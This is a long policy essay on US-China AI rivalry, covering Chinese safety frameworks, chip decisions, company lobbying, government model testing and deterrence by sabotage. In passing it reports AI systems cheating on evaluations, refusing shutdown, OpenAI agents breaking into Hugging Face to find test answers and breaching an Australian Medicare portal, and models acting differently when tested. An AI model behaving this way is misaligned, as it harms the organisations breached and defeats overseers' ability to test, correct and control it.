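In the debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", the Believer's best evidence about the government is that the Politburo called for the development of "artificial general intelligence" in the spring of 2023. The Skeptic replies that the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, defined the term a few months later as general-purpose AI. The industry ministry then invited research proposals on "AGI" in a funding round that also covered the metaverse. It asked for data centres with 1,024 AI chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

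The Believer and the Skeptic also disagree about what China's AI spending shows. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced about $140 billion of support for AI over five years, and Alibaba later committed $52.4 billion over three. The Believer takes these sums as proof of commitment. The Skeptic points out that they average $28 billion and $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China's money was also meant for robots, drones and new materials.

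ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. It added that its verdict could change if the state or large investors concentrated resources in one place and officials also changed their tone. There is now a little evidence of both. DeepSeek, which says its goal is AGI, is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society, and officials have started writing about AI that improves itself. But the government has announced no central project, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still didn't think that China was acting in public like a country trying to reach ASI first.

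### What Chinese officials write about losing control

China's internet regulator has published a safety framework every year since 2024. In the 2025 version, which Mint quotes, it wrote that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources, copy itself and end up "competing with humanity for control". Officials who have read that passage know of the idea that humans could lose control of AI.

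TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an updated framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September. In the Chinese preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether AI will outrun human foresight and control. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the update also discusses models that cheated on their evaluations and refused to shut down.

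These statements are unusually direct for a government publication, but they may not reflect the leadership's own forecast. OhmyNews says that 26 research institutes, universities and companies helped write the update, so it mainly shows what Chinese experts know. It also includes a political grievance alongside the catastrophic risks, classing foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI. And the committee calls promoting innovation the "first priority", so the document is not an argument for slowing down.

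In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's official English text. He then opposed "overstretching" national security, a complaint about American chip controls. DigiChina's *Forum*, in which specialists discuss the speech, warns that "controllability" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control. Xi could therefore have been thinking of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off or of a chatbot that criticises the party.

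The rules officials have written since then, and shortly before, suggest that they worry about something between the two. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, gives both examples and concludes that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable.

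China's leaders might not be able to govern advanced AI. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Aqib Zakaria saw no procedure in the Chinese government for catching a dangerous new model before its developer released it. His colleague Irene Zhang suspected that the regulator knows more through informal contact with the laboratories than its written rules imply. If Zakaria is right, Beijing is relying on its ability to control AI but hasn't built some of the controls it would need.

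### American chips refused, Chinese chips built

The government's handling of chips is better evidence of what it believes than its speeches are, because it involves a sacrifice. When the United States agreed to sell H200s, China could have imported hundreds of thousands of them, but it kept most out.

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk attributes this to how long China's leaders think they have before ASI arrives. Suppose Chinese chipmakers need five years to match the H200. If ASI is three years away and decides who wins, turning down the H200 could mean losing. If ASI is fifteen years away, China gives up some progress now but gets ten years with a domestic supply that nobody can cut off. A leadership that refuses the chips is acting as though ASI is further away.

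China has other reasons to refuse the American offer. Analysts at Fudan University think it is a compromise, meant to keep Chinese customers without giving China a stable source of computing power. Buyers who accepted would depend on Washington, which had already changed its policy on the H20 twice and might change course again. Chen wants "independent control" of key technologies, including advanced chips. But a government in a hurry would probably import every chip it could get while it built its own industry, and accept that Chinese chipmakers would lose some orders for a few years.

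The refusal may also have harmed China less than it seems to have. Until the American rule of November 2026, Chinese companies faced fewer restrictions on renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Chinese government could keep American chips out of China and still let its laboratories use them in Malaysia or Singapore.

Spending on domestic chips is harder to interpret. In 2024 China set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund, worth $47 billion. ChinaTalk's Skeptic accepts that the sum is large but replies that ordinary economic or military aims could justify it. Sun (2026) reports from official statistics that Chinese factories made 279.8 billion integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, 23.1 percent more than a year earlier. That total counts a washing machine chip the same as an AI processor, so it shows that the industry is growing fast but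 not what the growth is for. Caixin Global's *The US-China AI competition has entered deep waters* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 15 percent, against 75 percent for the United States.

In October 2026 China also proposed controls on its own exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Beijing has evidently begun to regard some AI as a strategic asset, but the exemption is broad enough to cover its companies' best open models. If the government were trying to keep a path to ASI secret, it would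 have restricted open releases first.

### Why the question is hard

Chinese leaders know that foreigners read what they publish. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses this as diplomacy, and a country that is behind does have good reason to play down a race. If Washington thought China was racing to build ASI, it would probably tighten its chip controls, and it might consider sabotage. But the leadership would also publish a calm plan if it really was calm.

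China's public plans are weak evidence of whether it is secretly racing to build AGI, as a rough example shows. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that it is. She expects a secret racer to leave AGI out of its public plans 80 percent of the time, and a government that isn't racing to leave it out 95 percent of the time. After reading AI Plus, which omits AGI, she should lower her estimate only to about 17 percent. Suppose she also thinks a racer would have turned down the H200s 20 percent of the time, and a non-racer 60 percent of the time. The refusal then lowers her estimate to about 7 percent. If she instead decides that a racer with rented chips abroad would have refused half the time, her estimate falls only to about 15 percent. The argument about China's intentions therefore depends heavily on what else could explain the refusal.

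Speeches also have more than one audience. ChinaTalk's staff interpreted Xi's July speech as an appeal to developing countries and a reassurance to Chinese researchers who feared a crackdown. Schneider compared it to Xi's 2017 Davos speech praising openness, which China followed within weeks with economic pressure on South Korea.

Chinese officials have the same trouble reading Americans. In a September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and also for chip controls and other measures to slow China. The next Monday a foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook, according to Mint. An official who already believed that Washington wanted to hold China back would have seen the essay as confirmation, as Jervis would predict. Yet Beijing also accepted that AI was dangerous. A day later a spokesman said that safeguards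 were needed to prevent it from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

### Ignorant, or unconvinced?

If China isn't racing, that could be because its leaders don't understand what ASI would be, or because they understand it and think it is remote. These two kinds of government would be equally slow to race now but would behave very differently later:

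| What leaders might believe | What they do with offered foreign chips | What they do if AI visibly begins to improve itself |
|---|---|---|
| They haven't grasped what ASI could be | Judge them by price and dependence | Treat it as another good product |
| They understand ASI but think it is remote | Judge them by price and dependence | Change policy quickly |
| They think ASI is near and want it first | Take as many as they can get | Speed up further |

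The chip decisions are evidence against the last belief but can't distinguish between the first two. The safety frameworks can, at least for the people who wrote them, because they must understand recursive self-improvement to write about it. It is harder to tell whether Xi understands it. Schneider thinks that every Chinese policy document he has seen treats AI as a "normal technology", something to make cheap and export like any other product. Zakaria adds that, on this view, wanting AI to be both open and safe is no more contradictory than wanting an open internet with good cybersecurity.

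People in Chinese laboratories may think ASI is remote because their own models are less advanced. Some engineers told the *Wall Street Journal* that their models trail American ones by months or more, and that an existential threat seems distant. Zilan Qian points out that researchers at American laboratories may see more dangerous behavior because they work with more advanced systems. If so, China's leaders are learning about the dangers from people who have not yet seen them.

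Chinese officials reacted with alarm to Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, and quickly pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, about four months after Anthropic announced the model, Z.AI said that it had. If China's leadership came to believe in ASI, it might likewise try to catch up, even though its own regulator has written about machines competing with humanity for control.

China's leadership may not have to rely on an American company's claims next time. If Z.AI's project on self-improvement succeeds, the first convincing evidence that ASI is near could come from a laboratory in Beijing.

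## Where governments get their picture of AI: companies, surprises and official testing

Officials learn about the best AI systems mainly from the companies that build them, and those companies want contracts, permits and favourable rules from the same officials. Satellite photographs, which can reveal missiles, can't show what an AI system can do. Governments have only recently begun to test models themselves, and they still see little of what companies keep in-house.

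### How companies sold the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied this relationship in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). They traced how technology companies talked about a race with China and which policies they hoped to get by it. Lu sets out much of the evidence, drawn from testimony, advertisements and lobbying, in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These are some of the examples:

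| When | Who | The claim | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors | Lighter rules after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety testing |
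| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan from a company with military contracts |
| 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions of China in its advice on the AI Action Plan | Faster data centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Altman made his claim to American intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Zuckerberg made his to the Senate, two years after jogging around Tiananmen Square to charm the Chinese government. Wang made his in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement addressed to President Trump, the day after Wang attended the inauguration.

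These cases fit Snyder's account of well-organised groups that exaggerate a foreign threat because they gain from it. AI companies also know more about their technology than almost anyone in government, so an official who doubts their warnings has few other people to ask. But Snyder's coalitions hold together by giving each member the policy it wants, and some AI companies want policies that conflict. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic argues that it wins by keeping them out of China, so an official who believed both companies about the race still might not know whether to approve chip sales to China.

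It is harder to show that the companies gave officials the idea, because officials were already receptive to it. American alarm began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the story came largely from state officials and policy commentators who saw AI as vital to national security.

Lu acknowledges that some of the advocates were also sincere. She cites a *WIRED* investigation that traced the first chip controls to a handful of people, including Jason Matheny, who had researched risks to human survival at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, senior Biden officials began to worry that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. The controls they favoured cost American chipmakers sales, so Snyder's theory explains the controls less well than it explains Scale AI's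 advertisement.

Parts of the warning were also correct. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Beijing is "running several different AI races" and that its ambitions deserve a response. Chan meant races in efficiency, adoption and robotics as well as in powerful models. Companies had good evidence for their warning that Chinese laboratories were capable, but much less for their claim that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. An official who heard both claims in one speech could easily have accepted the second because the first was true.

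### What officials learned from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back without regard to whether China would restrict its own. Within days Senator Schumer told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and used it to argue for more action by both parties. Each man took R1 as support for his own policy. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that efficient models would need fewer chips.

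*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how people in the two countries talked about R1 in the following months. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the American export rules. A House committee took this as proof that the controls had gaps. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as proof that they had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. On the Chinese forum Zhihu, engineers who supported DeepSeek pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

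All of them could point to the same hardware, as Jervis would expect when evidence is ambiguous. R1 did show that a Chinese laboratory could get close to the frontier with far less computing power than most people thought necessary. The evidence on cost was easier to misread. In its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure covered the chip time for one run and left out earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget was misleading.

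The belief that Chinese models would be good and cheap has lasted. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The fear that China was about to overtake the US has weakened, and the reaction to V4's release in the spring of 2026 was muted. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind the frontier.

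According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The last figure comes from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a general test of AI models. The gap in scores doesn't measure how far behind in time the Chinese model is, and scores bunch together when a test no longer separates the best models well. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

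Investors' first conclusion held up worst, since neither government gave up on building huge data centres and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build faster. The argument over export controls is as unsettled as it was in January 2025. McGuire thinks V4 shows that the controls work, while Bloomberg's report on the September model says China's progress raises doubts about them. A surprise like R1 can correct an estimate of a rival's abilities, but it has done very little to settle how anyone should respond.

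### When the companies changed their story

In May 2025 Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to find the answers to a test. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world as a "hoax".

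Amodei followed this on 30 November with "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which outlined a law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators working inside the company much the same access as employees. The government could block a model it considered unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Although Amodei had changed his mind about the pace of development, he still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

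Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that Sacks, who had left the White House job in March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of capturing regulators through "fear-mongering", in a dispute that apparently began with the company's support for a California transparency law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 he said of a plan for testing models before release, "China's gonna win if we do this", quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Because Sacks gave the same answer to a disclosure law and to a power to block models, he was probably not responding to the details of either.

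He has a case, because rules that require expensive testing are a heavier burden for a start-up than for Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the proposed evaluators may not be very independent. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gets some of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. Anthropic's Jack Clark has replied to the older charge about start-ups by saying that simple rules that exempt them could help the whole industry.

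But almost everyone in this argument has an interest, and governments would find few disinterested experts on AI to listen to. Lu describes Sacks as an investor in Meta and xAI, among other companies. Lu's article also discloses that the same foundation, under its new name, is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article.

### How much is an interested warning worth?

An official needs to ask how much more likely the company would be to give the warning if it were true than if it were false. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the unreleased models are dangerous. If they are, she expects the company to call for regulation 90 percent of the time. If they aren't, she still expects it to do so 60 percent of the time, because the rules would also hurt its competitors. Hearing the call should then raise her estimate only to about 14 percent.

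Suppose the company delays its next model. She might expect a delay 30 percent of the time if the danger is real and 5 percent of the time if it isn't, since a delay costs money and lets rivals catch up. Her estimate that the danger is real should then rise to 40 percent. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is therefore better evidence than an essay, though six weeks is short and the company announced the delay while asking for a law.

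Sacks came close to proposing this test himself. "Go ahead," he wrote to Amodei and Altman in a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that if they didn't, the public would know they were seeking regulatory capture. The first point is reasonable, but the second ignores the trust dilemma, in which a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI both kept going, Sacks would learn very little about what either of them believed.

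The same test applies to warnings about China. Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that regulation would help Chinese competitors, and in August 2026 he still stressed the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He would have had reason to say these things whatever China was doing. Companies give stronger evidence when they admit something that hurts them, as OpenAI did when it published a report on how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

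In the same September post, Sacks told the two men, "I don't see what you see in the lab." He was complaining about their demands, but it is startling that the president's chief outside adviser on science had to write this, because weighing people's motives is a poor substitute for seeing what is in the lab.

### What governments can check for themselves

Britain has set up an AI Security Institute to test AI models, and the United States has CAISI. CAISI's work on DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows how such testing can add to what a company reports. It tested the model on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, using some private tests, and found it weaker than DeepSeek's report suggested. V4 Pro performed closer to GPT-5, then eight months old, than to the newer American models that DeepSeek had compared it with.

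Official tests aren't necessarily neutral. CAISI reported that the gap between the two countries was growing, while the private firm Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady, and The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. Rendall and colleagues also point out that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Missile inspectors never had this problem, and it means that a government could run every test correctly and still get the wrong picture.

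CAISI could test V4 Pro without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download it. The best American models are closed, so the government depends on their makers for access. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary access to top models for up to 30 days before release, as Conner describes. That is enough time to find out whether a model can help hackers, but a company could use a model in its own laboratory for half a year before the access period began, and the model might help to build the next one during that time.

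Some models may never be released. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. If the companies do so, the 30 days would never begin for those models. CAISI's comparisons with China would also become less useful, because they measure the gap between public models, while the systems that matter most for the racing argument would be private.

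Fearon's theory assumes that a state at least knows its own strength but has trouble convincing its rival of it. With AI, companies hold that strength, so a president may have to guess at it, and the rival might even know more. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that make a trained model work. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he adds that this would give Beijing fuller access to frontier models than Washington has. He offers no proof of the theft, but if it is happening, nothing in the June order would rule out Beijing having the fuller access.

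Governments also hear about accidents late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a small breach is evidence of how AI agents behave outside the laboratory, and for three months the Australian government had to judge that behaviour without knowing about this one.

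Congress has several proposals to consider that would help officials understand American AI, though none would correct a mistake about China. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei's plan would also require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to him. Wiblin sees signs that compulsory reports to Congress could win enough votes to override a presidential veto.

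### How a false belief in a race can make itself true

Suppose that Beijing is not racing to build ASI, but Washington believes that it is. The mistake could correct itself, or it could go like this:

1. Washington acts on its belief. It restricts chips, loosens safety rules and announces that it means to dominate.
2. Chinese officials see these actions and not the mistake behind them, so they conclude that the United States wants to hold China down or get an unbeatable lead.
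3. Beijing spends more on its own chips and models, and Chinese experts who recommend caution lose influence.
4. Washington takes the spending as proof that it was right, and speeds up.
5. After enough rounds, Chinese leaders decide that they can't afford to come second. They begin the race that Washington had imagined.

There is evidence for most of these steps. The White House published its AI Action Plan three days before the 2025 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, was in the city for the conference and heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening claim about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

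The evidence for the third step is more mixed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) follows the growth of open AI in China as American controls tightened. The timing fits the idea that the controls changed how Chinese companies innovate, but both governments had favoured open-source AI before the controls became severe, so some of the growth might have happened anyway.

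Liu and Widder describe the fourth step, in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and later cite those measures as proof of the race. Their clearest example is the H800. American export controls led Nvidia to make this weaker chip, DeepSeek did well with it, and its success became an argument for more controls. At this stage the belief in a race only looks truer, because DeepSeek's success would have looked the same if its founder had wanted only customers.

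The belief becomes true only at the fifth step, when Chinese leaders change what they want. Lu finds no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. But Verity Harding, who runs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, warns in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly. Chinese leaders could come to believe they are in such a race by watching the US government, even if no Chinese company tried to convince them.

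The US government can interrupt the process at the fourth step on its own. Before officials treat a Chinese move as proof of a race, they can ask what China would have done if it only wanted to stop depending on American chips. It would have subsidised its own chipmakers, turned down some of Nvidia's chips and tried to get the world to use its models, which describes most of what China has done so far.

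## Deterrence by sabotage and the role of what leaders believe

A government that thought its rival was about to build ASI might try to stop the project by force. Katzke and Futerman count this among the main dangers of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the same threat could also help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, whose advertisement had urged President Trump to win the AI war, ran Scale AI at the time.

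They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state tries to gain dominance through AI because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they aren't advocating attacks. They expect states to consider sabotage anyway, and want governments to agree on rules that would make it less likely to escalate.

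Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because the biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

The plan asks a lot of governments. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. They also want to keep the most dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors. Governments that understand very little can still stumble into a race, but MAIM would work only if both sides understood a good deal:

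| | The state making the threat must know | The state building ASI must know |
|---|---|---|
| **The project** | That it exists and what it is for | That its rival will find it |
| **Timing** | How long it has left to act | That its rival will act in time |
| **The red line** | Which steps would justify an attack | Which steps would bring one |
| **The attack** | That it would stop the project without starting a ruinous war | That its defences would fail and its rival isn't bluffing |

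### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks has suggested one red line that a state would cross by having thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most likely route to ASI.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. MIRI favours an international halt to frontier AI, so he doesn't object to the aim of stopping such projects, but he thinks the red line is the weakest part of the plan. It comes so late that a rival might have almost no time to react, and a state could approach it in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less.

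METR thinks AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But as far as outsiders can tell, people still direct the research there, so the company hasn't crossed Hendrycks's line. A rival would have to decide how much more automation it could tolerate.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets instead until its rival let inspectors in, but he thinks states would see that as blackmail and resist.

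Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to act. They also think a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. States could clarify their limits by talking, and if that failed, early, minor sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

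The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because vague threats work best when the other side at least knows which behaviour they cover. A state that shuts down a rival's power grid knows that it is attacking, but a laboratory that gives its AI systems a little more of the research each month may see this as ordinary business, and its government may not be paying attention.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see either more easily and would have more time to respond. But states would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to agree.

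### Whether sabotage would work

Nuclear deterrence relies on near certainty that retaliation will succeed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that sabotage is far less certain to succeed. A state can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere, and as methods improve it may be able to spread training across many sites. Abecassis adds that developers who detect sabotage of a model can restore an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

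Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or suffered the attack. It might as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

Suppose a decisive military advantage is worth 100 to a government, an ASI project costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If a rival's sabotage would stop the project 80 percent of the time, racing is worth 10 (20 percent of 100, minus the cost of 10), so the government races. The threat of sabotage deters it only if sabotage would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. But if the rival would also do 20 worth of damage to the government's power grid and other targets, racing is worth −10 even if sabotage still stops the project only 80 percent of the time, so the government does not race.

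This is why Abecassis thinks the plan would probably have to rely on broader punishment, which is much more likely to escalate. Deterrence also depends on what the racing government believes the odds are. If that government overrates its defences, it will race anyway, and both sides will end up in the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage could be useful even if it didn't stop the race. It might steer a state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on defences instead of research. They also argue that a state that kept going through repeated minor attacks and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions, so its rivals could justify stronger measures. This last argument ignores the security dilemma, because a government that was only afraid of its rival's project would also protect its laboratories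 and keep going.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that nobody might know who had carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the risk of losing a project can deter a state whoever the saboteur is. They are right about the damage, but their reply conflicts with their claim that early sabotage sends a message. If engineers can't tell whether China, a criminal gang or a faulty cable caused a training run to fail, their government learns nothing about China's red line.

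Sabotage could still be common. A cyberattack can cost so little that a state might try one even with a small chance of success. Both sides could therefore end up attacking each other's laboratories even if threats of sabotage fail to prevent a race.

### Why a serious attack may be unlikely

Small acts of sabotage carry little risk, but an attack big enough to stop an ASI project would be dangerous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even riskier, and China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than launch one. Governments also regard training AI as normal business and bombing another country's companies as an act of war. They would have to reverse both attitudes for MAIM to work.

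In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what tempts states to attack early and how far AGI would create those temptations. They consider attacks by states that want the advantages of AGI for themselves and by states that want to deny them to a rival. They rate the danger much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Burdette also co-wrote the article "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

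Karl Mueller of RAND, one of his co-authors on that article, gives some reasons in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Leaders usually avoid large risks when they can see them. China might also be content to let Americans reach AGI first if it expected to steal the research and make better use of it. An attack would destroy that research. Or China's leaders might doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

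In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds ASI. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

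The first of these estimates is about what China's leaders will believe. If it were 30 percent, the total would fall to about 11 percent. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow, but he notes that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China's leaders have kept most American chips out of the country, which suggests they don't yet expect an American ASI to end their power.

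Hendrycks and Khoja think such doubts underrate governments. They argue that spies and military hackers prepare to disrupt a rival's technology even when little is at stake. They also argue that many American security analysts already understand the argument about ASI, so Chinese analysts probably do too. They may well be right about analysts, but a president or general secretary would have to order the attack, and would need to be far more confident than an analyst who only recommends monitoring a laboratory.

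Drawing on Burdette and Demelash's research, Anthropic's Jack Clark writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He says experts therefore have to choose between telling policymakers how much AI might change the world and saying little in the hope that AI will bring stability when it arrives. He says most people would choose to inform policymakers, but that the case for doing so isn't conclusive.

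Delaney advises people who think mutual sabotage is safer than an American sprint to try to make China more worried about ASI, and even to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that China can see into American projects. He advises those who prefer the sprint to protect data centres and convince Beijing that the United States won't use its lead to crush China. He also recommends work on verification and AI safety, because it would be useful under both strategies.

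### When a false belief is enough

In his chapter in the RAND collection, Fearon challenges the belief behind deterrence by sabotage. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, and argues that none of it is likely to undo nuclear deterrence. A state could do that only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or building a nearly perfect defence against them.

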